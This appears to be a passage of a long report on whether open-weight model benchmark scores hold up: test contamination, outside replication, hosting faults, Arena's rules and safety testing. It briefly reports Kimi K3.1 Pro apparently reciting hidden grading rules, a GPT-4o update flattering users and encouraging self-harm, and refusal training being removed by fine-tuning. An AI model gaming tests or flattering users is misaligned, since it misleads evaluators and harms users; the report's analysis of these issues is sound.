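| Tmax | Agent tasks | Any shared sequence of 13 tokens in the task descriptions | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a smaller relative; 0% overlap |

Finding no matches between the training data and the test questions can mean little if the developers compared the wrong things. The Tmax developers compared task descriptions, so their method wouldn't catch a copied solution under a new description. The Arctic-SWE team found no matching task identifiers, but it points out that its sources name tasks differently from the benchmark, so the identifiers could never match.

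How well token matching detects test questions also depends on the language. A common tokenizer splits an Arabic word into 4.17 tokens on average, so a sequence of eight tokens would cover less than two words and match many unrelated texts. The Jais developers used their own tokenizer, which produces only 1.86 tokens per word. Even so, about half of the matches in Arabic Wikipedia were religious passages that both the article and the test quoted.

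In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team acknowledges that its check for test questions misses paraphrases and translations, and that it had not finished removing matches from some of the data. These details are more useful than a statement that the data was "decontaminated". But even a full count of removed examples doesn't show how much they would have raised the score.

### How many developers disclose overlap

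In 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, all with published scores on public tests. Nine models met a fairly low standard. The developers of four had released their training data, so anyone could search it for test questions. The developers of the other five, which included Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, had published a method for checking the data for test questions, along with the results. The remaining 21, including models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia, did not meet the standard.

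Zhang and colleagues argue that a score on a public test needs an overlap figure, just as a statistical estimate needs a confidence interval. A developer chooses which benchmarks to report, so it should either publish the overlap for each one or release the data. They also tried to get developers to use one shared protocol, because different n-gram settings make the figures hard to compare. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others had a reason to take part.

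Disclosure had not improved much by December 2025, when Wan and colleagues found that no company in their transparency index, not even IBM, adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the test questions. Companies with good results have little to gain from publishing a figure that could cast doubt on those results, especially if their competitors don't publish one.

### Qwen2.5 and half-finished problems

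Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested released weights by giving each model the first 60% of a maths problem and letting it continue. A model that has never seen the problem can sometimes guess a few final words, but it should rarely reproduce a long ending exactly. The table gives the share of problems for which each model wrote the missing 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
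|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when shown only 60% of each problem's text. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it answered 2.0% of the shortened problems correctly. Llama scored 2.4% on the shortened MATH-500 problems and 1.0% on the shortened LiveMathBench problems.

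The newer tests are an important control because if Qwen2.5 were just unusually good at guessing how maths problems end, it should have completed some of those too. Wu and colleagues' results are very strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in the model's training data, although they can't show whether Alibaba knew. Alibaba had published an overlap analysis for Qwen2, the previous generation, so an analysis of one model offers little assurance about the next.

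The overlap may also explain why reinforcement learning can raise Qwen2.5's math scores even when the rewards are random. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a 50% chance of a reward whatever its answer, and its MATH-500 score rose noticeably. Llama gained little or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards helped the model retrieve remembered answers. This is plausible, but long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The chat format had also lowered the model's starting score, and much of the gain came from the model adapting to that format. Either way, a developer who tests a training method on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 could credit the method with an improvement mostly unrelated to better reasoning.

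### Four base models from 2026

Qin and colleagues used a stricter check on four newer base models. They gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem in HumanEval.

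They counted a question as reproduced only if the model wrote all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval questions reproduced | GSM8K questions reproduced | Original average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
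| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. It also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main question set, while the other three models reproduced none of it. ERNIE is a badly compromised starting point for anyone who plans to fine-tune it and report scores on these tests.

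The recalculated average is a poor estimate of ability, however, because a model might have solved many of the reproduced questions anyway. ERNIE originally scored 98.6% on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. The published figures imply that it also correctly answered about 97% of the questions it did not reproduce. On GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, it correctly answered about 92% of the reproduced questions and about 86% of the others. Some of the others may have been in the training data too, so this comparison doesn't establish how much memory helped. But it suggests that the 16.6-point drop is closer to a measure of how much of the tests the model had seen than of how much this raised its score.

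The strict rule can also undercount. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions, and ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of it. None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 problem with its answer, but that doesn't prove that their developers had removed those problems from the training data.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The evidence about post-training is less direct. Agents working on Terminal-Bench tasks cannot see the tests that grade them. Qin and colleagues describe an earlier audit of these attempts by Schaeffer and Räuker. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from the tests in 23.3% of its attempts, as if the rules were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

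Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the source of one of Moonshot's headline scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on six.

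Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they look. When asked to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but a model that knows a lot about choral music might guess those. In a task about radioactivity, it rejected a calculation step by citing an instruction that did not exist, despite a concern about the physics, and its answer passed the hidden test. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as good guessing.

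A language model judged which statements counted, and the tested model had only one attempt at each task. Even if it had passed all nine tasks only because it recalled the rules, its score on the 63 tasks would have been about 14 points too high. The real effect could be much smaller, or larger if the model used other rules without stating them.

### Fresh and rewritten tests

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Benchmark makers can also keep questions private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers on questions about company reports. The questions stayed off the public web until publication. Once such questions are public, later models may train on them.

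The dates of test questions can help show whether a model has already seen them, but only if readers know when its training data ends. *PROBE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents find bugs, checked whether agents did better on bugs with earlier or later fixes and found no sign of a difference. This check can reveal overlap between the training data and the test only if the model's cut-off date falls within the period when the bugs were fixed. DeepSeek gives no cut-off date in its description of V4's data, so an outsider would have to guess whether the check applies to V4.

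*DeepSeek-V4* cites V4-Pro's good results on the tool-use tests MCP Atlas and Toolathlon as evidence that the model's skills extend beyond DeepSeek's own software. The results are some evidence of that, but both tests are public, so the scores alone can't rule out overlap between the test questions and the training data.

Another option is to rewrite old questions, as MaxxBench does by changing the requirements or starting code in 89 DeepSWE tasks. Qin and colleagues ran both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They took this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the original tasks.

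But the new versions may simply be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail, and new tests may be faulty and reject correct work. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some coding tests require details that the task never mentions, so a model that hasn't seen those tests will often fail them, while one that has memorized them may pass.

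To separate memory from difficulty, a tester needs a comparison that controls for difficulty. For example, people could solve both versions, or the tester could include a model whose training ended before the original tasks came out. If that model's score also falls by 14 points, difficulty is probably the cause. The two drops on MaxxBench differ by only 2.5 points, so comparing them doesn't show whether memory or difficulty is responsible. Some of its changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames, barely make the tasks harder, so a large drop on those tasks would be better evidence that a model had learned a habit from the originals.

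In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K and checked that people solved both sets at similar rates. Several model families still did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about equally well on both.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Anyone with the weights can run these continuation tests and read the probability the model gives to every token. One method compares the probability of a test set in its published order with that of shuffled copies. The published order should not be more likely unless the model was trained on the questions in that order. Another method looks for words to which the model gives very low probability, which should be rarer in text it was trained on.

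These methods can show that a model saw a test, but not that it didn't. They tend to miss questions that appeared only once or twice in training, and Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could fine-tune a model not to repeat its training text. The methods can also raise false alarms. All four base models reproduced between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and a model can write the second from the first.

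An auditor needs the training data to find out how often a test question appeared, at which training stage and with what answer. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) explains that an auditor with the full training corpus can search it directly, while methods that infer a question's presence from the model alone miss some overlap. For most open-weight releases, only the developer can search the corpus.

With the data, researchers can also measure the effect of overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested whether overlap explained why one way of choosing training text gave better scores. The researchers removed every row that shared a 13-word sequence with a test, 0.13% of 630 million rows, and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. The advantage remained, so copied questions could not have caused it, though the filter would have missed paraphrases. Nobody outside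 Moonshot could run this experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Even with all the training data available, it can be unclear whether a model has seen a test question. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an argument that membership in a training set can be "blurry" for ordinary language. The training data may contain half of a question, the same problem with new numbers, or the news article that a reading test quotes. A developer that reports an overlap of 2% therefore needs to say which of these it counted.

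## Do the scores hold when outsiders test the released weights?

Scores mostly hold on tests that require a single answer. When the model has to work as an agent, outsiders often get lower scores than the developer, in one case by 24 points. The software around the model appears to be the main cause. The best-known mismatch occurred in April 2025, when Meta advertised a chat rating that belonged to a model it hadn't released.

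### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of prominent open-weight models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights on cloud-based chips with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model of November 2025, and published the results beside its scores for four older open-weight models. The table compares CAISI's scores with those the developers reported at release. The CAISI figures for V4-Pro come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives them to one decimal place.

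| Model | GPQA Diamond, developer | GPQA Diamond, CAISI | SWE-bench Verified, developer | SWE-bench Verified, CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 57.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 66.0 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss | 80.1 | 71.2 | 62.4 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.5 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.1 | 90.4 | 80.6 | 73.6 |

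On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, five of the six pairs agree to within about two questions. The exception is gpt-oss, probably because the two scores used different reasoning effort settings. OpenAI reports 80.1 at high effort and 73.1 at medium effort, and the medium score is close to what CAISI measured. CAISI's table doesn't give an effort level for gpt-oss.

The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, at least for V4-Pro, because CAISI used GPQA Diamond to check that it had installed the model correctly. If the score had been low, CAISI would presumably have looked for a fault and rerun the test.

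On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, all six of CAISI's scores are lower than the developers' own, by 7 to 24 points. The standard error on a test of this size is about two points, so chance can't explain most of these gaps. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. Closed models also scored lower in CAISI's tests. GPT-5, for example, scored 63.0 in CAISI's test and 74.9 in OpenAI's, so the gaps are poor evidence that open-weight developers in particular exaggerate.

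CAISI also describes the benchmark as having 489 problems instead of the usual 500. Even if V4-Pro had solved all 11 missing problems in DeepSeek's run, removing them would lower its score only from 80.6 to 80.2.

DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gap, possibly because of how it was trained and tested. DeepSeek tested it with Agentless, a fixed procedure that leads the model through finding the fault and writing the repair. CAISI's usual agent leaves the model to choose its own commands, which DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 to do. The gap for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek did train as an agent, is less than a third as large.

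Agent scores can also agree, as Moonshot's score for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE did with the official leaderboard's. Outside results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model were close to DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek reported 55.5 on AIME 2024. Ai2 and Hugging Face each tested the model, and the lower of their scores was little more than one problem below DeepSeek's.

### Tests the developer didn't choose

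CAISI's main finding about V4-Pro was that it lagged the best American models by about eight months. By DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. These are some of the scores that CAISI measured, in percent:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
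|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | No result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It was far behind on the last three in the table, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. (CAISI estimated its hacking score from a subset of the tasks.)

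To combine the results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

CAISI fits these values to the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means that Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. Each of the five subject areas has equal weight, so V4-Pro's lead on three mathematics tests counts no more than its deficit in abstract reasoning. A different weighting would change the estimated lag.

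CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking tests that make a model look bad. Its chart of the disagreement with DeepSeek is less neutral, because one half shows only benchmarks where V4-Pro trails.

V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI has kept off the public web. These two scores don't indicate a problem specific to DeepSeek's training data, such as training on the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, scored almost the same as V4-Pro on both benchmarks. PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply.

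CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7 for GLM-5.2, with a standard error of 4.5, well below the 60 it had measured for the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. Z.ai's claim therefore fails on both tests in CAISI's harness, though GLM-5.2 might do better in a harness that suits it. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, and it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

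### The same weights on different hosts

CAISI ran these models itself. Many users and testers instead pay a hosting company to run the models on its own machines, and two hosts can return noticeably different answers from the same weights.

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users complained that they couldn't match its benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these complaints to the wrong temperature or top-p setting. The company responded by locking both values in its own service when the model is reasoning. It then compared its service with other hosts and found widespread differences.

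Hosts may also quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The rounding errors are small, but they are more likely to change a token somewhere in an answer that is thousands of tokens long. Faults in the KV cache can also go unnoticed in short answers. This cache stores intermediate results so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Moonshot therefore checks hosts on AIME 2025, where the model's answers are long. Kimi K2.6 averages 98.4 over 32 attempts on Moonshot's own service, and a host that scores much lower probably has a fault.

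Quantisation doesn't always noticeably lower a model's scores. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai appears to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. The quantised model still matched Z.ai's two published scores.

Agents add another source of trouble. To use a tool, a model writes the tool's name and inputs in a strict format, and the host's software, called a parser, has to recognise this and pass it on. Moonshot tests the process by sending the same 4,000 requests to each host. It checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does in Moonshot's own service, and whether each call follows the required format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 for two models. This selection shows the share of tool calls in a valid format:

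| Host or serving software | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host that handles one model perfectly can do badly with the next, as DeepInfra did. Even small failure rates matter when an agent makes many calls. If 85% of calls are valid, an agent that needs ten valid calls in a row and can't retry will get them only about 20% of the time.

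The other measure is an F1 score for whether the model calls a tool at the right moments. It falls when a host misses calls or makes unnecessary ones. Nebius scored 50.6% with Kimi K2 0905, and its totals imply that it made only about 485 of the 1,274 calls that Moonshot's service made. With Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes made nearly all of the 1,958 expected calls but also about 1,700 unnecessary ones. A perfect score isn't realistic, because the model picks its words partly at random. When Moonshot reran its own service, it averaged 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% for Kimi K2 0905.

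vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one of these failures in detail. vLLM is free software that many hosts use to run models. On Moonshot's test, vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls with the published weights of Kimi K2 0905, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The weights were fine, but an engineer found three faults in the software and files used with them.

The worst fault was in the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. The template should end that text with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It added the marker only when it received a certain option, but vLLM dropped that option because, for security, it passes on only options that a template explicitly declares. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. A mismatch in the handling of empty messages also put stray characters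 into the prompt. The last fault was in the parser, which discarded whole tool calls if the model labelled them in a slightly different style.

After the fixes, the F1 score was 83.6%, which means vLLM's results matched those of Moonshot's service about as closely as the service's own results match across repeated runs. The number of valid calls rose to 1,007 of 1,325. Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component that blocks invalid words as the model writes, and vLLM had no equivalent. The service's perfect format scores therefore depended on both the weights and extra software that people who downloaded the weights didn't get.

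These tests measure tool calls, so they don't show how much a poor host lowers benchmark scores. They are also a year old, and some hosts have probably fixed their faults since. Moonshot now gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can test their systems before release.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula developers use to train reward models. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

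Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted the model with an Arena rating of 1417, the second highest on the site. The post attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" but didn't explain that this version differed from the one readers could download from the same page.

Users soon noticed that the experimental model and the released one behaved differently. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. Its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth.

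In a statement on 8 April, Arena wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and change its rules. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd.

In a partial reply, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. He said users had noticed uneven quality because hosts were still setting up the model. That could plausibly explain the first few days, given what later happened with Kimi K2, but it can't explain the Arena rating,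 because Arena had confirmed that the experimental model was customised.

When he left Meta, Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time of the release, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder quotes him in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The released Maverick was a respectable model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research institute was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Small differences in rating can also change a model's place on Arena's leaderboard. But readers of the launch post couldn't tell that the Arena rating didn't apply to the released weights, and Meta published no technical report that might have told them.

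Meta's claims about long documents held up worse. It advertised context windows of one million tokens for Maverick and ten million for the smaller Scout, and reported good results at finding a planted detail in a long text. Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow a plot. At 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1%, Scout 15.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Following a plot is a different and harder skill than finding a detail, and many uses of long documents depend on it.

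### The Leaderboard Illusion

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined records of about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity, which helped show who had made the unnamed ones.

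"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on its leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories. A developer could see the private ratings, release the variant it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

Picking the best-scoring of several variants, like picking the best of several harnesses, can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the share of wins is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6.3 rating points. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, but with 27 variants, the chance that at least one will is about 46%. The highest of the 27 scores is expected to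 be 2.0 standard errors above the variants' true level. The table gives the expected inflation for other cases, ignoring ties and any uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

| Equally good variants | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
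| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but these are hard to reconcile. In one place, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants differ. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena has the better case on how much luck affects the scores.

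The researchers also ran an experiment on the site, entering the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can use that noise to gain places by entering a model twice and keeping the higher score.

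Real differences between variants can affect scores more than luck does. Two versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model, and that any large gain must reflect a better model. This defence works only if people can use the variant that won the votes, and with Maverick they couldn't. A gain of 13 or even 22 points from luck also seems far too small to explain the 30 places between Maverick's two versions.

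Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address unpublished scores. Arena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. But a reader who sees one rating can't tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena also showed some models to voters far more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Frequent appearances give a developer more of the public's prompts to learn from. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also sees every prompt the model receives, while one whose open-weight model runs on someone else's machines could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

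| Type of model | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| Closed | 61.4% |
| Open-weight (83 models) | 29.7% |
| Fully open (41 models) | 8.9% |

Arena complained that the researchers had understated open models, which by its own count made up 40.9%. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about which models count as open. Arena also defended the unequal rates, saying that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that the largest companies tend to have the best models.

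To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't measure a gain in human votes. It is still reasonable evidence that a developer can train for the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write without improving the model much on other tasks.

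### Arena's rules since then

Arena changed some of its rules within weeks. Under the May 2025 version of its policy (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena labelled the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones. If a variant's rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the expected error to about 8 points, and adding 27,000 reduces it to about 1. Arena also began publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it had almost entirely stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

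By the end of April 2026, Arena had dropped the threshold of ten models. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any score that includes votes from before the release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy also addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a developer that wants a model listed before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the listing until it can test the model again.

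Arena still lets developers test multiple variants privately, the main practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. They had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a stated number of variants, such as three at a time. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the latest version of Arena's rules, sets no fixed limit and keeps the precise results private to the developer. Arena now shows most public models equally often, with some adjustments, and corrects the ratings for any differences in how often they appear. It has retreated slightly on publishing data. In May 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but the current rules mention only a fraction of the data.

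### Limits of outside testing

Outside testers also make mistakes that can unfairly lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis first gave Llama 4 Scout 36 points on its index. The Decoder reported that Scout rose to 43 after Artificial Analysis changed its marking software to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick gained only one point from the same change. For a few days, much of the apparent gap between the two models came from how Scout phrased its answers.

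CAISI nearly had a similar problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, enough to drop it from among the best models to well behind them. Using the developer's recommended prompt seems fair, but the mathematics scores that CAISI lists for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 match those it had published two months earlier, so it apparently didn't try the prompt on them.

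When an outside score is lower than the developer's, a reader often can't tell which is closer to the model's ability. After a week with a model, an outside tester may not have found the best way to use it, while its developer has had months and an incentive to keep trying. CAISI gave each model a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified. This treats the models equally but may cut off one that works slowly and thoroughly. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers may get less from these closed models than the scores suggest.

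Outside tests can also cover fewer subjects than the developer's own. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, and CAISI's account of the results covers hacking, while Moonshot's table for the model has 45 benchmarks on many other subjects.

Testers can have their own interests. CAISI is part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a competitor, and CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a warning about national security risks. Its findings haven't all favoured American companies, since it also reported that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, according to its *FAQ*. Several of the researchers who criticised Arena work for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. Moonshot competes for customers with the hosts it grades.

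Readers can worry less about these interests when the test methods are published. Moonshot has released its test program and half of its requests, so a host that disputes a result can rerun much of the test. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private, so nobody outside CAISI, including Z.ai, can check the score of 41.7.

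## What do releases report about safety testing?

A developer's safety results describe the model it tested. Customers of a closed model use nearly the same model, behind filters that the developer controls. People who download an open-weight model can modify it before using it, so results that were accurate at release may not describe a copy that later causes harm.

People who download an open-weight model can also keep it after someone finds a flaw in it. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which has more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If that model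 had a similar flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't withdraw the old one.

The UK AI Security Institute points out that monitoring, screening software and bans on abusive users all require control over access. These safeguards therefore don't reach people who run the weights themselves. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users can switch it off. Refusal training stays in the weights, but further training can undo it, sometimes by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals.

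Deliberately removing refusals takes some skill, but one person can do it and share the modified model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. A test of how often the original model refuses harmful requests is useful to a school that plans to run it unmodified, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

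Testers have to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, as well as how often it refuses. The nonprofit SaferAI measured both for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and its abilities were only a few months behind those of the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

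For GLM-5.2, the capability result matters more than the lack of refusals, because even if the model had refused every task, someone could have trained the refusals away and kept the abilities. The same caution applies to the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do well on all five of the index's tests, including one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques, and still lose its refusals once someone retrains it.

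### Testing a modified model

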